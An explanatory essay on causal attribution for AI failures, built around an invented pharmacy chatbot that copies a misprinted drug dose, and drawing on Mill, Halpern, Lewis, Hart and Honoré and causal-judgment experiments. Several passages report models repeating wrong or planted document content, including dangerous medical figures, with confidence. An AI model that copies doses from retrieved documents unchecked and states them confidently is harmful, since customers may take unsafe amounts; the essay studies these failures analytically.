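# Does a model failure have a root cause, and who decides?

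## What does it mean to say that something caused a model to fail?

Root cause analysis (RCA) is a family of structured methods for finding out how and why an incident happened in order to prevent a repeat. Hospitals adopted it from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A root cause is the factor that investigators name as the underlying origin of a failure, usually with the promise that fixing it will prevent a repeat. A contributing factor is anything they list as having helped cause the incident, without claiming that it was the root cause. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, a critique of the method's disappointing record in hospitals, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) first criticize the name, because it implies a single cause.

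That implication seems doubtful for AI systems. A chatbot's answer depends on text that strangers wrote years earlier, on what its developers rewarded during training, on the documents in front of it, and on somebody's decision that nobody needed to check. If any one of these had been different, the answer might have been different too, so it isn't obvious what would justify an investigator in calling one of them the cause.

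In an invented case, a pharmacy runs a chatbot on its website. A customer asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug, which is 5 mg. The chatbot retrieves the drug's leaflet, which misprints the dose as 50 mg. The model behind the chatbot copies numbers from documents without checking them. Its training rewarded confident answers, so it states the figure without any caveat. A more hesitant model would have given no number and sent the customer to the pharmacy counter. No pharmacist reviews the answer before the customer reads it.

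*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave six language models questions together with a document containing an altered answer. Of the 1,294 questions, 249 concerned drug doses, and the altered doses ranged from 0.1 to 10 times the true figure. Across all subjects, when a model knew the right answer unaided and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. But the models copied less often as the altered figure moved further from their own answer. In one case, where the true maximum dose of olanzapine was 30 mg, GPT-4o copied a false 45 mg and ignored a false 300 mg. Those models were therefore more likely to reject a tenfold misprint than a smaller one. But *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested nine newer frontier models on false medical evidence, and they reasoned from it with high confidence even when it was dangerous or absurd, as in a case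 study that used a toaster as the treatment.

### Where a cause could lie

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, that is learned in training rather than set by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of this process. Developers first collect and filter a huge number of examples, largely from the internet. In pretraining, the model processes these examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. Fine-tuning continues the training on smaller, more specific datasets. In reinforcement learning, developers reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they don't, which adjusts the weights again.

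Then somebody builds a product around the model. They write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. They may also connect tools, such as a search function or a database, and add filters that block harmful text. When a customer types a question, the weights stay the same, but the layers compute new values, called activations, that depend on the input. After release, developers collect feedback and fix problems.

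The pharmacy's failure has causes in most of these places. The leaflet came in through a tool. The habit of copying numbers is stored somewhere in the weights and appears in the activations when the customer asks. The confident tone comes from the rewards. The pharmacist's absence is a deployment decision, which examining the network would not reveal. An engineer with access to the weights and an inspector with access to the staff rota would start looking in different places, and each would find something that contributed to the failure.

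### The "but for" test

At a minimum, they would find causal relevance. A factor is causally relevant to an outcome if changing it, with other factors suitably held fixed, would change the outcome or its probability. The philosopher Woodward gives a similar definition in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, where he describes causal relevance as, roughly, the right kind of counterfactual dependence when other factors are controlled for. "Counterfactual" means that the claim is about what would have happened had things gone otherwise.

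The simplest test for causation comes from the courts, where lawyers ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this "but for" test is appealing because people assessing responsibility care whether the act made a difference or the bad result would have happened anyway.

All four factors in the chatbot's failure pass the test. If the leaflet had been correct, the customer would have read 5 mg. A model that checked numbers would have caught the misprint, and one rewarded in training for admitting doubt would have given no figure. If a pharmacist had read the output, the answer would not have reached the customer.

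They pass because the example has a conjunctive structure, in which the outcome needs all the factors. A disjunctive structure is one in which any single factor is enough. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates the difference with a forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Let L, M and F stand for lightning, match and fire, each with the value 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the fire needs both, then

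F = min(L, M),

and setting either L or M to 0 puts the fire out. If either would do, then

F = max(L, M).

The pharmacy case has the same form as the first equation, but with four terms instead of two. An investigator who applies the test honestly finds all four causes but no ranking. The customer's question and the working website are also causes under this test, because the customer wouldn't have read 50 mg if either had been missing.

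Language models sometimes produce inconsistent outputs from identical inputs, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so a single rerun with a corrected leaflet might come out right by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) recounts how the philosopher David Lewis handled this kind of case, using the example of a bomb wired to a Geiger counter. Somebody turns up a dial that makes the bomb much likelier to explode, and it explodes. It might have exploded on the low setting too, so the strict "but for" claim is false, yet turning the dial was surely a cause. Lewis proposed that the explosion depends on the dial if its chance would have been much lower without the turn. Applying this test to the pharmacy chatbot takes many reruns. If the chatbot gives 50 mg in 70 runs out of 100 with the misprint and in 2 out of 100 without it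 (these numbers are invented too), the misprint counts as relevant, even though no single run was bound to go wrong.

All of this concerns what caused one event, the answer that one customer got. Philosophers call this actual or token causation, as distinct from type causation, which is a general tendency. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a type claim, while "thirty years of smoking gave David his cancer" is a token claim. The experiments of Wu and colleagues support a type claim, that wrong documents tend to produce wrong answers. They can't establish that this misprint produced this answer. Perhaps the model had learned the 50 mg figure during pretraining and would have given it whatever the leaflet contained. Conversely, a misprint could cause a wrong answer in one case even if models almost never repeat misprints of that size.

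### Where the test fails

The possibility that the model would have given 50 mg anyway complicates the "but for" test as well as the evidence. If the chatbot instead retrieved two leaflets with the same misprint, and either was enough to produce the error, the customer would still read 50 mg after we removed either one. By the "but for" test, neither leaflet would count as a cause, which would leave the wrong dose with no cause at all.

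Nobody accepts that verdict, but people correct it in different ways. When two culpable defendants each do something sufficient for the harm, Anglo-American law departs from the test and holds both liable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Halpern treats the two factors together as the cause and each one as part of a cause, because both have to change before the outcome does. Older versions of Halpern's definition counted each factor as a cause by itself, because they allowed the investigator to suppose the other was absent. The word "suitably" in the definition of causal relevance obscures this dispute over what an investigator may hold fixed, and at what value.

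Pre-emption creates a different problem for the test. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. By the test, Suzy's throw therefore didn't cause the bottle to shatter, even though her rock broke it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) has an example closer to the pharmacy case, in which a clerical error leads doctors to give a terminally ill patient too much morphine. The overdose kills her, though she would have died of the disease later without the error.

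Halpern handles this case by holding some facts fixed as they actually were. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle's survival doesn't depend on it, whichever actual facts we hold fixed. Woodward makes the same distinction and regards Billy's throw as causally irrelevant.

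Now give the chatbot a Billy. If it finds no leaflet, it falls back on an old dose table, and the table also has 50 mg. On the day in question it found the leaflet and never opened the table. The leaflet was the actual source of the wrong dose. But if the pharmacy responds by deleting the leaflet, the next customer gets 50 mg from the table. The pharmacy will have found the true cause, removed it, and prevented nothing. (Correcting the leaflet would have worked, so a good deal hangs on which alternative the investigator compares the actual event with. Philosophers call that alternative the contrast.)

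Even with a perfect rule for these cases, the investigator would first have to choose which variables to consider. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, points out that under the formal definition, something counts as a cause only relative to a causal model, meaning a chosen list of variables and equations linking them. No analysis can conclude that smoking caused Sam's lung cancer if smoking isn't on the list, or that the missing pharmacist was a cause if the pharmacy's list omits staffing. Halpern counts this as an advantage, since it moves the argument to whether the list describes the world well. That seems right, provided that somebody outside the investigation can see the list.

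### Relevance, selection and blame

"The misprint caused it" can mean at least three things. One is that the misprint was causally relevant, which a batch of reruns can test. Another is that the misprint deserves to be singled out from the other relevant factors. This is causal selection, which means calling one or a few factors "the cause" and treating the rest as background. The sentence can also be an accusation against whoever printed the leaflet.

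People switch between these without noticing, as an example from the philosophical literature shows. A gardener fails to water someone's flowers during a holiday, and the flowers die. The Queen doesn't water them either. If either had, the flowers would have lived, so the "but for" test treats the two omissions alike. Yet many people judge that only the gardener's omission caused the deaths. They may be making a judgment about causation. Or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests, they may be thinking of blame, and the Queen is so obviously not to blame that mentioning her would be silly. The missing pharmacist raises the same puzzle, since nobody at the leaflet's printing works reviewed the chatbot's output either. Philosophers disagree about whether people follow any principle when they select one cause among many.

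Halpern's 2014 paper shows with some arithmetic why responsibility and blame need their own treatment. Following earlier work with Hana Chockler, Halpern sets a factor's degree of responsibility at

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome hangs on that factor alone. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive, N is 0 and each has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's share is 1/6.

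In the pharmacy example, if there are two misprinted leaflets, each gets 1/2. In the original story every factor was already decisive, so the misprint, the copying, the rewards and the missing review all get 1. The formula is a sensible measure, but it doesn't identify a single root cause for that failure.

Blame depends on what people knew. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, the marksman with that rifle caused the death and has responsibility 1, while the other nine have 0. But if none of them knows who has the live bullets, Halpern's definition gives each the same degree of blame, 1/10, because blame is the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew or ought to have known. A doctor whose drug kills a patient through an unsuspected side effect caused the death but may be blameless, unless a competent doctor would have suspected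 the side effect. A developer who rewarded confident answers might defend the choice in the same way. That defence would depend on what developers knew at the time about confident models and bad documents, not on anything inside the network.

Suppose the chatbot reliably gives 5 mg when rerun with the corrected leaflet. The developer and the printer can both accept this result. The developer can still blame the printer, and the printer can still ask why a pharmacy let a chatbot give out doses without a pharmacist checking them.

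## Is it arbitrary to call one cause among many "the" cause?

The printer and the developer can agree about every rerun and still disagree about which factor was the cause. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that science could not settle such a disagreement, because people have no right to name a single cause. Later philosophers have mostly argued, for different reasons, that he was too strict.

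### The whole set of conditions

In *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill defines a cause as whatever the effect invariably follows. But an effect hardly ever follows invariably from one condition. When a man dies after eating a dish that many others eat safely, he dies because of the dish together with his constitution, his health that day and perhaps even the weather. Death invariably follows only from the whole combination, so Mill concludes that the combination is the real cause and that we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them".

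*Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, the chapter that contains this argument, also counts negative conditions, the absence of anything that would have prevented the effect. For example, an army is surprised because its sentinel was off his post. His absence didn't create the enemy, but the surprise would not have happened if he had been there. The missing pharmacist is also a negative condition.

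Mill knew that nobody talks this way. He explained that people tend to pick whichever condition came last, because the others were already in place. In the pharmacy, the model's habits, its training and the staff rota had been the same for months, whereas the chatbot retrieved the leaflet a moment before it answered. So the leaflet looks like the cause, though on this view it is no more closely related to the wrong dose than the rota is. People don't always follow this rule, either. When a chairman's casting vote passes a law, we sometimes say that he caused everything the law led to. His vote counted for no more than any other vote in favour, but we want to insist on his responsibility. Mill calls this way of selecting causes "capricious".

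The examples don't quite show that the choice is arbitrary. In the chairman example, the choice follows a purpose, and anyone who knew the purpose could have predicted the choice. Mill's definition is also stricter than it needs to be. Lewis (1973) reports in *Causation* that later philosophers loosened it while keeping his idea that causes and effects fall under regularities. They count as a cause any member of a minimal set of conditions that together guarantee the effect. On that version, the misprint is itself a cause, not just part of one.

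Lewis wanted to replace the regularity theory altogether, but his account, like that theory, does not single out one cause among many. He notes that people single out the causes that are abnormal or under human control, those they think good or bad, or just those they want to talk about. He writes that he has nothing to say about "these principles of invidious discrimination", because he is asking the prior question of what it takes to be one of the causes at all. On his account, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. An event is a cause of a later one if a chain of such dependences leads from the earlier event to the later one.

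Because causes of causes also count as causes, the list has no natural stopping point. It includes the typesetter's mistake, the hiring of the typesetter and the founding of the printing works. Bebb and Beebee point out in *Causal selection and egalitarianism* that, on a view like this, the Big Bang is among the causes of someone sending an email. They call such a view egalitarian because it gives every cause the same standing. An investigator who used it as a guide would never have a reason to stop adding to the list.

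Woodward reads Lewis as thinking that causal selection was too unsystematic, or too irrelevant, to be worth a theory. Lewis is less dismissive in his 1973 paper, writing in a footnote that an existing account of selection, in a 1965 book by the philosopher Morton White, would meet his needs. So he seems to have thought that a decent account was available and belonged to a different inquiry.

### What someone can control, and what is out of the ordinary

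R. G. Collingwood, a philosopher and historian, thought that the cause varies with the speaker. The forum post *Every Event has a Cause as Metaphysics* transcribes the key passage from his *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), which says that for any given person, the cause of a thing is the one of its conditions that this person can produce or prevent. People often ask for causes because they want to bring something about or stop it, and a condition they can't alter doesn't help them do that. So the cause of a furnace going out overnight is that the draught-door was not open wide enough, and the cause of seedlings dying is that nobody watered them.

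In Collingwood's best-known example, a car skids on a corner and overturns. For the driver, the cause is that he took the corner too fast. For the county surveyor it is the road surface, and for the manufacturer it is the design of the car. They don't contradict one another, because each names what he could have done differently.

In the pharmacy case, this means the printer should name the misprint, the developer the rewards or the copying, and the pharmacy's manager the missing pharmacist. In a real dispute, each party would probably name somebody else's contribution. If Collingwood is right, they would then be using the word "cause" for something other than finding out what they can do, most likely to assign blame.

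The principle has two weaknesses. It works only if each person controls exactly one condition, but the pharmacy's manager could correct the leaflet, put a pharmacist on duty or instruct the chatbot never to give doses. People also name causes that nobody controls. For example, they usually cite lightning as the cause of a forest fire, even though, as Woodward remarks, lightning strikes are not easy to intervene on.

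Collingwood could reply to the second point that control belongs to only one sense of "cause". *On the So-Called Idea of Causation* (Collingwood, 2014), a reprint of an essay from the 1930s, distinguishes three senses and recommends dropping the word in two of them. It says that people interested in control should speak of means and ends. This is good advice for anyone writing up a failure. Reruns can test the claim "Correcting the leaflet is a means of getting this chatbot to give 5 mg", and nobody would take it to imply that the other factors didn't matter.

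The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote *Causation in the Law* (1959) partly to answer Mill. They thought lawyers and ordinary people follow principles when they separate a cause from a mere condition. People usually ask for a cause when something has deviated from its normal course. A condition that is present whether or not things go wrong can't explain the deviation, so the cause must be something abnormal. Oxygen is a mere condition of a house fire, but it would be the cause of a fire in a factory that was supposed to keep oxygen out.

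Hart and Honoré's other principle is that people stop tracing a harm further back when they reach a free, deliberate and informed act. Suppose somebody drops a lit cigarette in some bracken, and just as the flames are dying, a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them. The stranger, not the person who dropped the cigarette, caused the forest fire.

By these standards the misprint looks like the cause of the wrong dose, provided that leaflets are usually right, because the model routinely copies numbers from documents. The principle about voluntary acts doesn't apply, because nobody intended the customer to read 50 mg. It would apply if somebody had planted a false leaflet to fool the chatbot. That person would then be the cause, and an investigator who followed Hart and Honoré would have a reason to stop there, even if the model had been very easy to fool.

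Abnormality is a problematic criterion because it depends on the reference class, the set of cases used to judge how unusual a factor is. Bebb and Beebee give the example of Jane, who eats lunch at her desk nine days out of ten but is at a café today because she accepted an invitation. Her absence from the desk is unusual for a weekday, but it happens every time she accepts an invitation. They also retell a story about scientists on Venus, where lightning is common and oxygen is rare. The scientists see a forest fire on Earth and would presumably say that oxygen caused it.

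The absence of a pharmacist is normal for answers that chatbots give on websites, but may be very unusual for answers that pharmacies give about maximum doses. Both frequencies are facts, but they don't determine which one the investigator should use. Hart and Honoré accepted that the standpoint of the person asking matters. In their example, a peasant may say that drought caused a famine, while an international food authority says that the cause was the government's failure to build up reserves.

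### Fixing the contrast

When the answer changes with the person asking, the question may be incomplete because it doesn't specify a comparison. Germund Hesslow argued in *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988) that people always explain a difference, namely why one thing behaved in a certain way when certain others did not. Conditions that all of these things share can't explain the difference, so once the comparison is fixed, the selected cause is whatever remains after the shared conditions are excluded. For example, oxygen doesn't explain why one barn burned and others didn't, because they all had oxygen.

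Jonathan Schaffer, in *Contrastive Causation* (2005), built this thought into causation itself. On Schaffer's view, "c caused e" is short for a longer claim with four places in it:

c rather than c\* caused e rather than e\*,

where c\* and e\* are alternatives to what actually happened. Bebb and Beebee explain the idea with a poisoning. Any dose of 20 mg or more is fatal, and an assassin gives 25 mg. Giving 25 mg rather than nothing caused the victim to die rather than survive, but giving 25 mg rather than 20 mg did not. A court cares about the comparison with nothing, whereas an assassin who is annoyed about wasting expensive poison cares about the comparison with 20 mg. Both claims are true whoever is talking, and they don't conflict.

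To try this out on the pharmacy case, suppose also that a model that checked figures would have found the right dose in another source, and that a pharmacist would have held the answer back. We can then ask why the customer read 50 mg rather than 5 mg, or rather than no figure at all.

| What might have been different | What the customer would have read | A cause of 50 mg rather than 5 mg? | A cause of 50 mg rather than no figure? |
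|---|---|---|---|
| The leaflet gives the right dose | 5 mg | Yes | No |
| The model checks figures | 5 mg | Yes | No |
| Training rewards admitting doubt | No figure | No | Yes |
| A pharmacist reviews answers | No figure | No | Yes |

All four factors passed the "but for" test, but one contrast removes two of them and the second removes the other two. The developer who blames the misprint and the critic who blames the rewards have therefore answered different questions, and may not disagree about anything.

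Each list still has two entries, and Hesslow's comparison between cases helps to choose between them. Suppose that yesterday a customer asked the same chatbot about another drug and got the right dose. The model was the same on both days and only one of the leaflets had a misprint, so the misprint explains the difference. Now suppose that another pharmacy's chatbot retrieved the same faulty leaflet but gave 5 mg, because its model checked the figure. Both chatbots retrieved the misprint, so the first model's copying of it explains the difference.

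Hesslow and Schaffer are right, then, that much of the apparent freedom to choose a cause disappears once someone says what the failure is being compared with. Researchers who use software to locate causes inside a model also have to choose an input or an internal value to compare against.

But the choice of contrast needs a justification. In conversation, the context usually makes the contrast clear, and people seldom argue about it. The parties to an investigation do argue about it, because different contrasts favor different parties. Someone who asks "Why 50 mg rather than 5 mg?" assumes that the chatbot should have been answering questions about doses and should have answered this one correctly. Someone who asks "Why 50 mg rather than no figure?" assumes that it should not have given one. We can't determine which assumption is right from a table of counterfactuals, because that depends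 on what a pharmacy owes its customers.

Cost can also affect which contrast an investigator uses, without anyone noticing. Swapping a leaflet and rerunning the chatbot takes minutes, but finding out what the same model would have done after training on different rewards requires retraining it, which is far more expensive. An investigator with a small budget will therefore vary the documents rather than the training, and will tend to find the cause in the documents.

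So an investigator still has to make a choice, but it is now which contrast to ask about rather than which cause to name. That is still an improvement, because the investigator can write the question at the top of the report, where other people can object to it.

### Jack, the Queen and the ordinary concept

Agreeing on a contrast doesn't always single out one cause. In Bebb and Beebee's version of the story about the Queen and the unwatered flowers, Jack promised to water his neighbour's houseplant but watched television instead. The Queen also watched television. For both of them, the only alternative being considered is watering the plant. Schaffer's four-place relation therefore holds for the Queen's omission if it holds for Jack's, although most people want to name only Jack as the cause.

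Comparing cases works a little better. If Jack watered the plant during Jon's last holiday and it lived, the difference this time is that Jack didn't water it, whereas the Queen did nothing both times. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people would surely still single out Jack if Jon had never been on holiday before.

Bebb and Beebee use the example to put pressure on two views that many philosophers hold together. One is that our ordinary concept of causation is egalitarian. The other is that causation is a natural relation, meaning that whether one thing caused another doesn't depend on our interests, inquiries or conversations. The argument against the egalitarian view goes like this:

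1. The plant's death depends on Jack's failure to water it and on the Queen's failure in exactly the same way.
2. People judge that Jack's failure caused the death and that the Queen's did not.
3. These judgments express what people believe about causation, and not merely what they think is worth mentioning.
4. The judgments are true, and the people who make them are using the concept of causation competently.
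5. So our ordinary concept of causation does not treat all causes equally.

If the causation philosophers study is what this ordinary concept picks out, then causation isn't a natural relation either. Had the Queen made the promise instead, people would have blamed her failure for the plant's death. What killed the plant would therefore depend on who had made the promise, even if she and Jack had both spent Wednesday watching the same programmes.

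If this is right, examining a model, however thoroughly, can't identify the cause of its failure until somebody has said who was supposed to do what.

Bebb and Beebee show what follows if the premises hold, without endorsing the conclusion. They think a defender of the egalitarian view can reject either premise 3 or premise 4. Rejecting premise 4 means saying that the judgments are mistakes. Perhaps people want to blame Jack, and this makes them exaggerate his causal role. But philosophers who agree about the psychology can disagree about whether it is a mistake. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe think that people compare what happened with more normal alternatives, and that this is sensible because it directs them to useful interventions. Thomas Blanchard and Schaffer accept the same mechanism but call it a bias, like those that distort judgments of probability. It's hard to see how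 another experiment on the mechanism would decide between these views.

Someone who rejects premise 3 says that people are trying to be tactful or relevant rather than reporting their beliefs. If you tell a driver who needs petrol that there is a station down the road, but you know it is closed, your statement is true but misleading. Saying that the Queen's inaction killed the plant could also be true but misleading, because it suggests that she did something wrong. Experiments can test this idea more directly, but Bebb and Beebee find the results so far inconclusive.

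They also describe how a formal causal model can build in the favouritism. Some philosophers think a model should leave out possibilities that nobody takes seriously. If it leaves out the possibility that the Queen travels to Manchester to water a houseplant, it can't identify her failure to water it as a cause. Others set background factors to their normal values, which requires a view about what is normal. Investigators of an AI failure can do the same without a formal model. If nobody on the team takes seriously the possibility that the developer doesn't release the model, none of their analyses will identify the release as a cause.

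Woodward replies to Bebb and Beebee by denying that the two sides are disputing a single concept. People ask many kinds of causal question. They may ask about the total effect of one factor on another or its effect along one particular route, and about a general tendency or a single event. They may also ask whether a factor was relevant at all, or which of the relevant factors to single out. These questions are all about the same structure in the world, and their answers can differ without conflicting.

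Many answers to causal questions don't depend on norms or on what is usual. A poison is just as deadly however often people swallow it, and Suzy's rock broke the bottle whether or not she was allowed to throw it. So even if choosing one cause as "the" cause depends on promises and office rules, it doesn't follow that causal claims in general do. Woodward thinks this worry arises only for philosophers who treat judgments about what caused a particular event as basic and build all other causal judgments from them.

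He also doesn't think it is a problem that selection reflects people's goals. Once somebody has specified the goal or the question, whether an answer is correct is often an objective matter. For example, "What is the best route to the station?" has no answer until we know whether the traveller wants the shortest route or the flattest, but we can then find the answer on a map.

This way of thinking is more useful to an investigator, who needs a well-specified question more than the one true concept of causation. "We want to prevent a repeat" isn't specific enough in the pharmacy case, because changing any of the four factors would have prevented that answer. The investigator has to say what would count as a repeat, who is to prevent it and at what cost. "Which one change could the pharmacy make this month that would prevent the most wrong doses next year?" has an objective answer, even if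 it is hard to find. Woodward discusses several goals that selecting one cause might serve, but stating a goal clearly doesn't show that it was the right one.

### Who is prepared to change what

*A Job for Philosophers* (2018), an article about explanations of social inequality, goes further and argues that the goals are partly moral and political. On its account, people have to select some factors over others to give a causal explanation, and their selection depends on what they value and whom they hold responsible. So their moral and political commitments help determine which causal explanations they accept.

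The main example is poverty, which some people explain by the behaviour of the poor and others by low wages, discrimination or meagre benefits. *A Job for Philosophers* grants that both kinds of factor contribute, so the dispute is over which to single out. Surveys in many countries have found that, within a society, people who are male, white and middle class are more likely than people who are female, black and working class to point to individual behaviour rather than circumstances.

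The article links selection to values by drawing on the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, who holds that we select as causes the factors we are willing and prepared to change. We treat whatever we want to keep, or don't care about, as background. Marion Smiley, a political philosopher, adds that our choice depends on who we think has the power to prevent a harm, and on how much we expect them to give up to do so. On this account, "Wealthy people cause drug abuse" sounds odd because few people expect the wealthy to pay for rehabilitation centres. Kronfeldner and Smiley are concerned with what people think somebody should change, whereas Collingwood's driver named what he could change.

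The article's most striking evidence comes from Buenos Aires, where the state gave land titles to some squatters and not to others, for reasons unrelated to the squatters. Those who received titles became more likely to believe that hard work pays off and that people can succeed without the support of a large group. Since the two groups were otherwise alike, owning property probably changed the owners' beliefs. But these were general beliefs about success, so they don't directly show that the new owners would explain a particular family's poverty differently.

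The philosopher Kenneth Waters has argued that some selections of "the" cause rest on facts and not on interests. He says biologists single out DNA because it actually varies across a population while other necessary factors do not. *A Job for Philosophers* replies that in the case of poverty, both character and circumstances vary. Which factors vary also depends on the population. Within one pharmacy's records, every customer gets the same chatbot model and the same lack of review, and only the leaflets vary. Across the pooled records of a hundred pharmacies, models and staffing would vary as well.

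The article overreaches in one place, where it says that whether social benefits cause further poverty depends in part on moral beliefs. If the claim is that higher benefits would make more people poor, it is a claim about causal relevance, and nobody's morals affect whether it's true. Nor do anyone's morals affect how often a chatbot repeats misprints under two different reward schemes. Values can affect which relevant factor people call "the cause", but not which factors are relevant.

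Even with that restriction, one uncomfortable consequence of the argument is that more evidence may not end a dispute. The developer and the printer could have a complete record of the failure, including every activation in the network, and still name different causes because they disagree about who should have been more careful.

Another problem is circular reasoning. Investigators usually offer a root cause as the reason for a repair, for example that we should correct the leaflets because the leaflet was the cause. But if they picked the leaflet because they were prepared to change it, the finding gives no independent support to the repair. A company that would never consider retraining its model could investigate in good faith and find the cause somewhere else every time.

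The cause of a past failure could also change without any new discovery about the failure. When the customer read 50 mg, the absence of a pharmacist was part of the background. If the public later came to expect a pharmacist to check every dose a chatbot gives, that absence would become the obvious cause of the same event.

*A Job for Philosophers* recommends that people state their values openly so that others can criticise those values. An investigator could do this by listing, next to the cause, the relevant factors that nobody was prepared to change and why. The developer, the pharmacy and the customer are probably prepared to change different things, so the list would make clear whose willingness had determined the choice of cause.

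## What rule do people follow when they pick a cause, and does it serve them?

Mill called the ordinary way of picking a cause capricious. Psychologists have since tested this by telling people short stories in which an outcome had more than one cause and asking how much each one caused it. The answers are regular enough that a short formula predicts many of them.

### The professor and the pens

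In the best-known story, which Knobe and Fraser published in 2008, the receptionist of a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take them anyway, and the receptionist keeps emailing reminders. One Monday morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to take an important message and finds no pens left.

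She would have had a pen if either the professor or the assistant had not taken one, yet participants agreed much more strongly that the professor caused the problem. Rarity can't be the reason, because professors in the story take pens all the time. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes two follow-ups that suggest that the rule against professors taking pens matters instead. When the department let professors take pens too, participants were significantly less inclined to name the professor. The other follow-up kept the rule but said that assistants never took pens and professors always did. Participants still tended to name the professor and not the assistant, even though the assistant had now done something unusual.

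Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that people compare events with normal alternatives, where "normal" covers what ought to happen as well as what usually happens. So it is more natural to think "if only the professor had bought his own pen" than to think the same about an assistant who was entitled to one.

The rating of one factor also depends on how normal the other factor is. In a board game that Icard and colleagues describe, Alex wins if a coin comes up heads and two dice total more than a set number. He gets heads and a 12, and wins. Participants gave the coin less credit when Alex had needed more than 11, an unlikely total, than when he had needed more than 2. When either the coin or the dice was enough to win, this difference disappeared.

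### A formula for causal strength

Icard and colleagues wanted one measure that would predict all of this. They started from the idea that people judge a cause by repeatedly imagining how things might have gone. Suppose that C and E both happened, and we want to know how strong a cause of E people will take C to be. The procedure goes like this:

1. Imagine a case in which C either happens or doesn't. The more normal C is, the more often we imagine it happening.
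2. If C is absent from the imagined case, test its necessity. Keep the other factors as they actually were and see whether E disappears. If it does, C scores a point.
3. If C is present, test its sufficiency. Let the other factors vary and see whether E still happens. If it does, C scores a point.
4. Repeat many times and take the average score.

The average approaches

strength of C = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency.

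P stands for how readily people imagine C. This rises when C is common and also when C is permitted, so P isn't quite a frequency. Icard and colleagues don't specify how the two influences combine, and their experiments test the formula's predictions, not whether people actually run these simulations.

Now take a conjunctive structure with one other factor, A, and suppose that both happened. If we keep A and remove C, the outcome disappears, so C's necessity is 1. If we keep C and let A vary, the outcome happens whenever A does, so C's sufficiency is P(A). Putting these in gives

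(1 − P(C)) × 1 + P(C) × P(A) = 1 − P(C) + P(A)P(C).

C's score falls as C becomes more common, unless A is certain to be present. (Woodward's draft mistakenly has it increasing at this point.) A's score is the same expression with the letters swapped, and subtracting it from C's score leaves P(A) − P(C). So the rarer factor always scores higher, by the difference between the two probabilities.

In a disjunctive structure where both factors happened, removing C doesn't change the outcome, because A is still there. C's necessity is therefore 0. Its sufficiency is 1, because C is enough by itself. The whole formula reduces to P(C), so the more common factor scores higher here.

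Icard and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had considered this reversal, so they tested it. They recruited 480 people online and gave each of them one story about two characters, Suzy and Billy. Suzy always followed the rules, while Billy followed them in some versions and broke them in others. In one story a fault deletes data if anybody logs in to a company's network, and Suzy and Billy log in at the same moment. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. A second experiment, with another 480 people, replaced rule-breaking with events that were merely unlikely. These are the average ratings, after the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the story (54 in the first experiment and 110 in the second):

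| The factor that participants rated | Outcome needed both factors | Either factor was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Billy follows the rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Billy breaks the rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| A likely event | 4.58 | 4.67 |
| An unlikely event | 5.58 | 3.89 |

The right-hand column is evidence against the idea that people only exaggerate the role of whoever they want to blame. Billy's rule-breaking is just as bad when either login would have been enough, but his ratings went down in that case. Icard and colleagues allow that blame may have some effect of its own. In the one conjunctive story with a good outcome, breaking the rule raised Billy's rating by less, perhaps because people don't like to credit a wrongdoer with a success. A later study with 1,008 participants, *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, found support for two further predictions of the same model.

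One dissent is *Two types of typicality* (2012), which separates two types of statistical norm and argues that judgments about agents follow responsibility. Its experiments went against the near-consensus at the time that people pick whatever is statistically unusual. But it appeared before anyone had found the reversal. Responsibility also could not explain results from stories without agents, which Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) set out to collect in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*.

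The researchers showed people animations in which two moving balls, A and B, headed for a stationary ball, E. Each moving ball had a blocker in its path that sometimes stopped it and sometimes let it through, and the researchers varied how often. In some versions E went through a gate only if both balls hit it, and in others one was enough. Participants then chose between two statements, for instance that E went through because A got past its blocker, or because B did. When both balls were needed, people overwhelmingly chose the ball that was usually blocked. When either was enough, they chose the ball that usually got through. The formula predicts both results, and neither depends on people thinking that a ball did something wrong.

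### Two analysts and one wrong dose

To apply the formula to the pharmacy's chatbot, we consider only two factors, the misprint and the model's tendency to copy numbers unchecked, and treat the rewards and the missing pharmacist as fixed. The wrong dose needed both factors. To keep the arithmetic simple, we also assume they are independent, so that a misprint makes unchecked copying neither more nor less likely. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't quite true, since the size of a misprint affected copying.

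Suppose that the pharmacy's analyst looks at a normal year of business. One leaflet in a hundred has a misprinted dose, and the model copies figures unchecked nine times out of ten. Then the scores are

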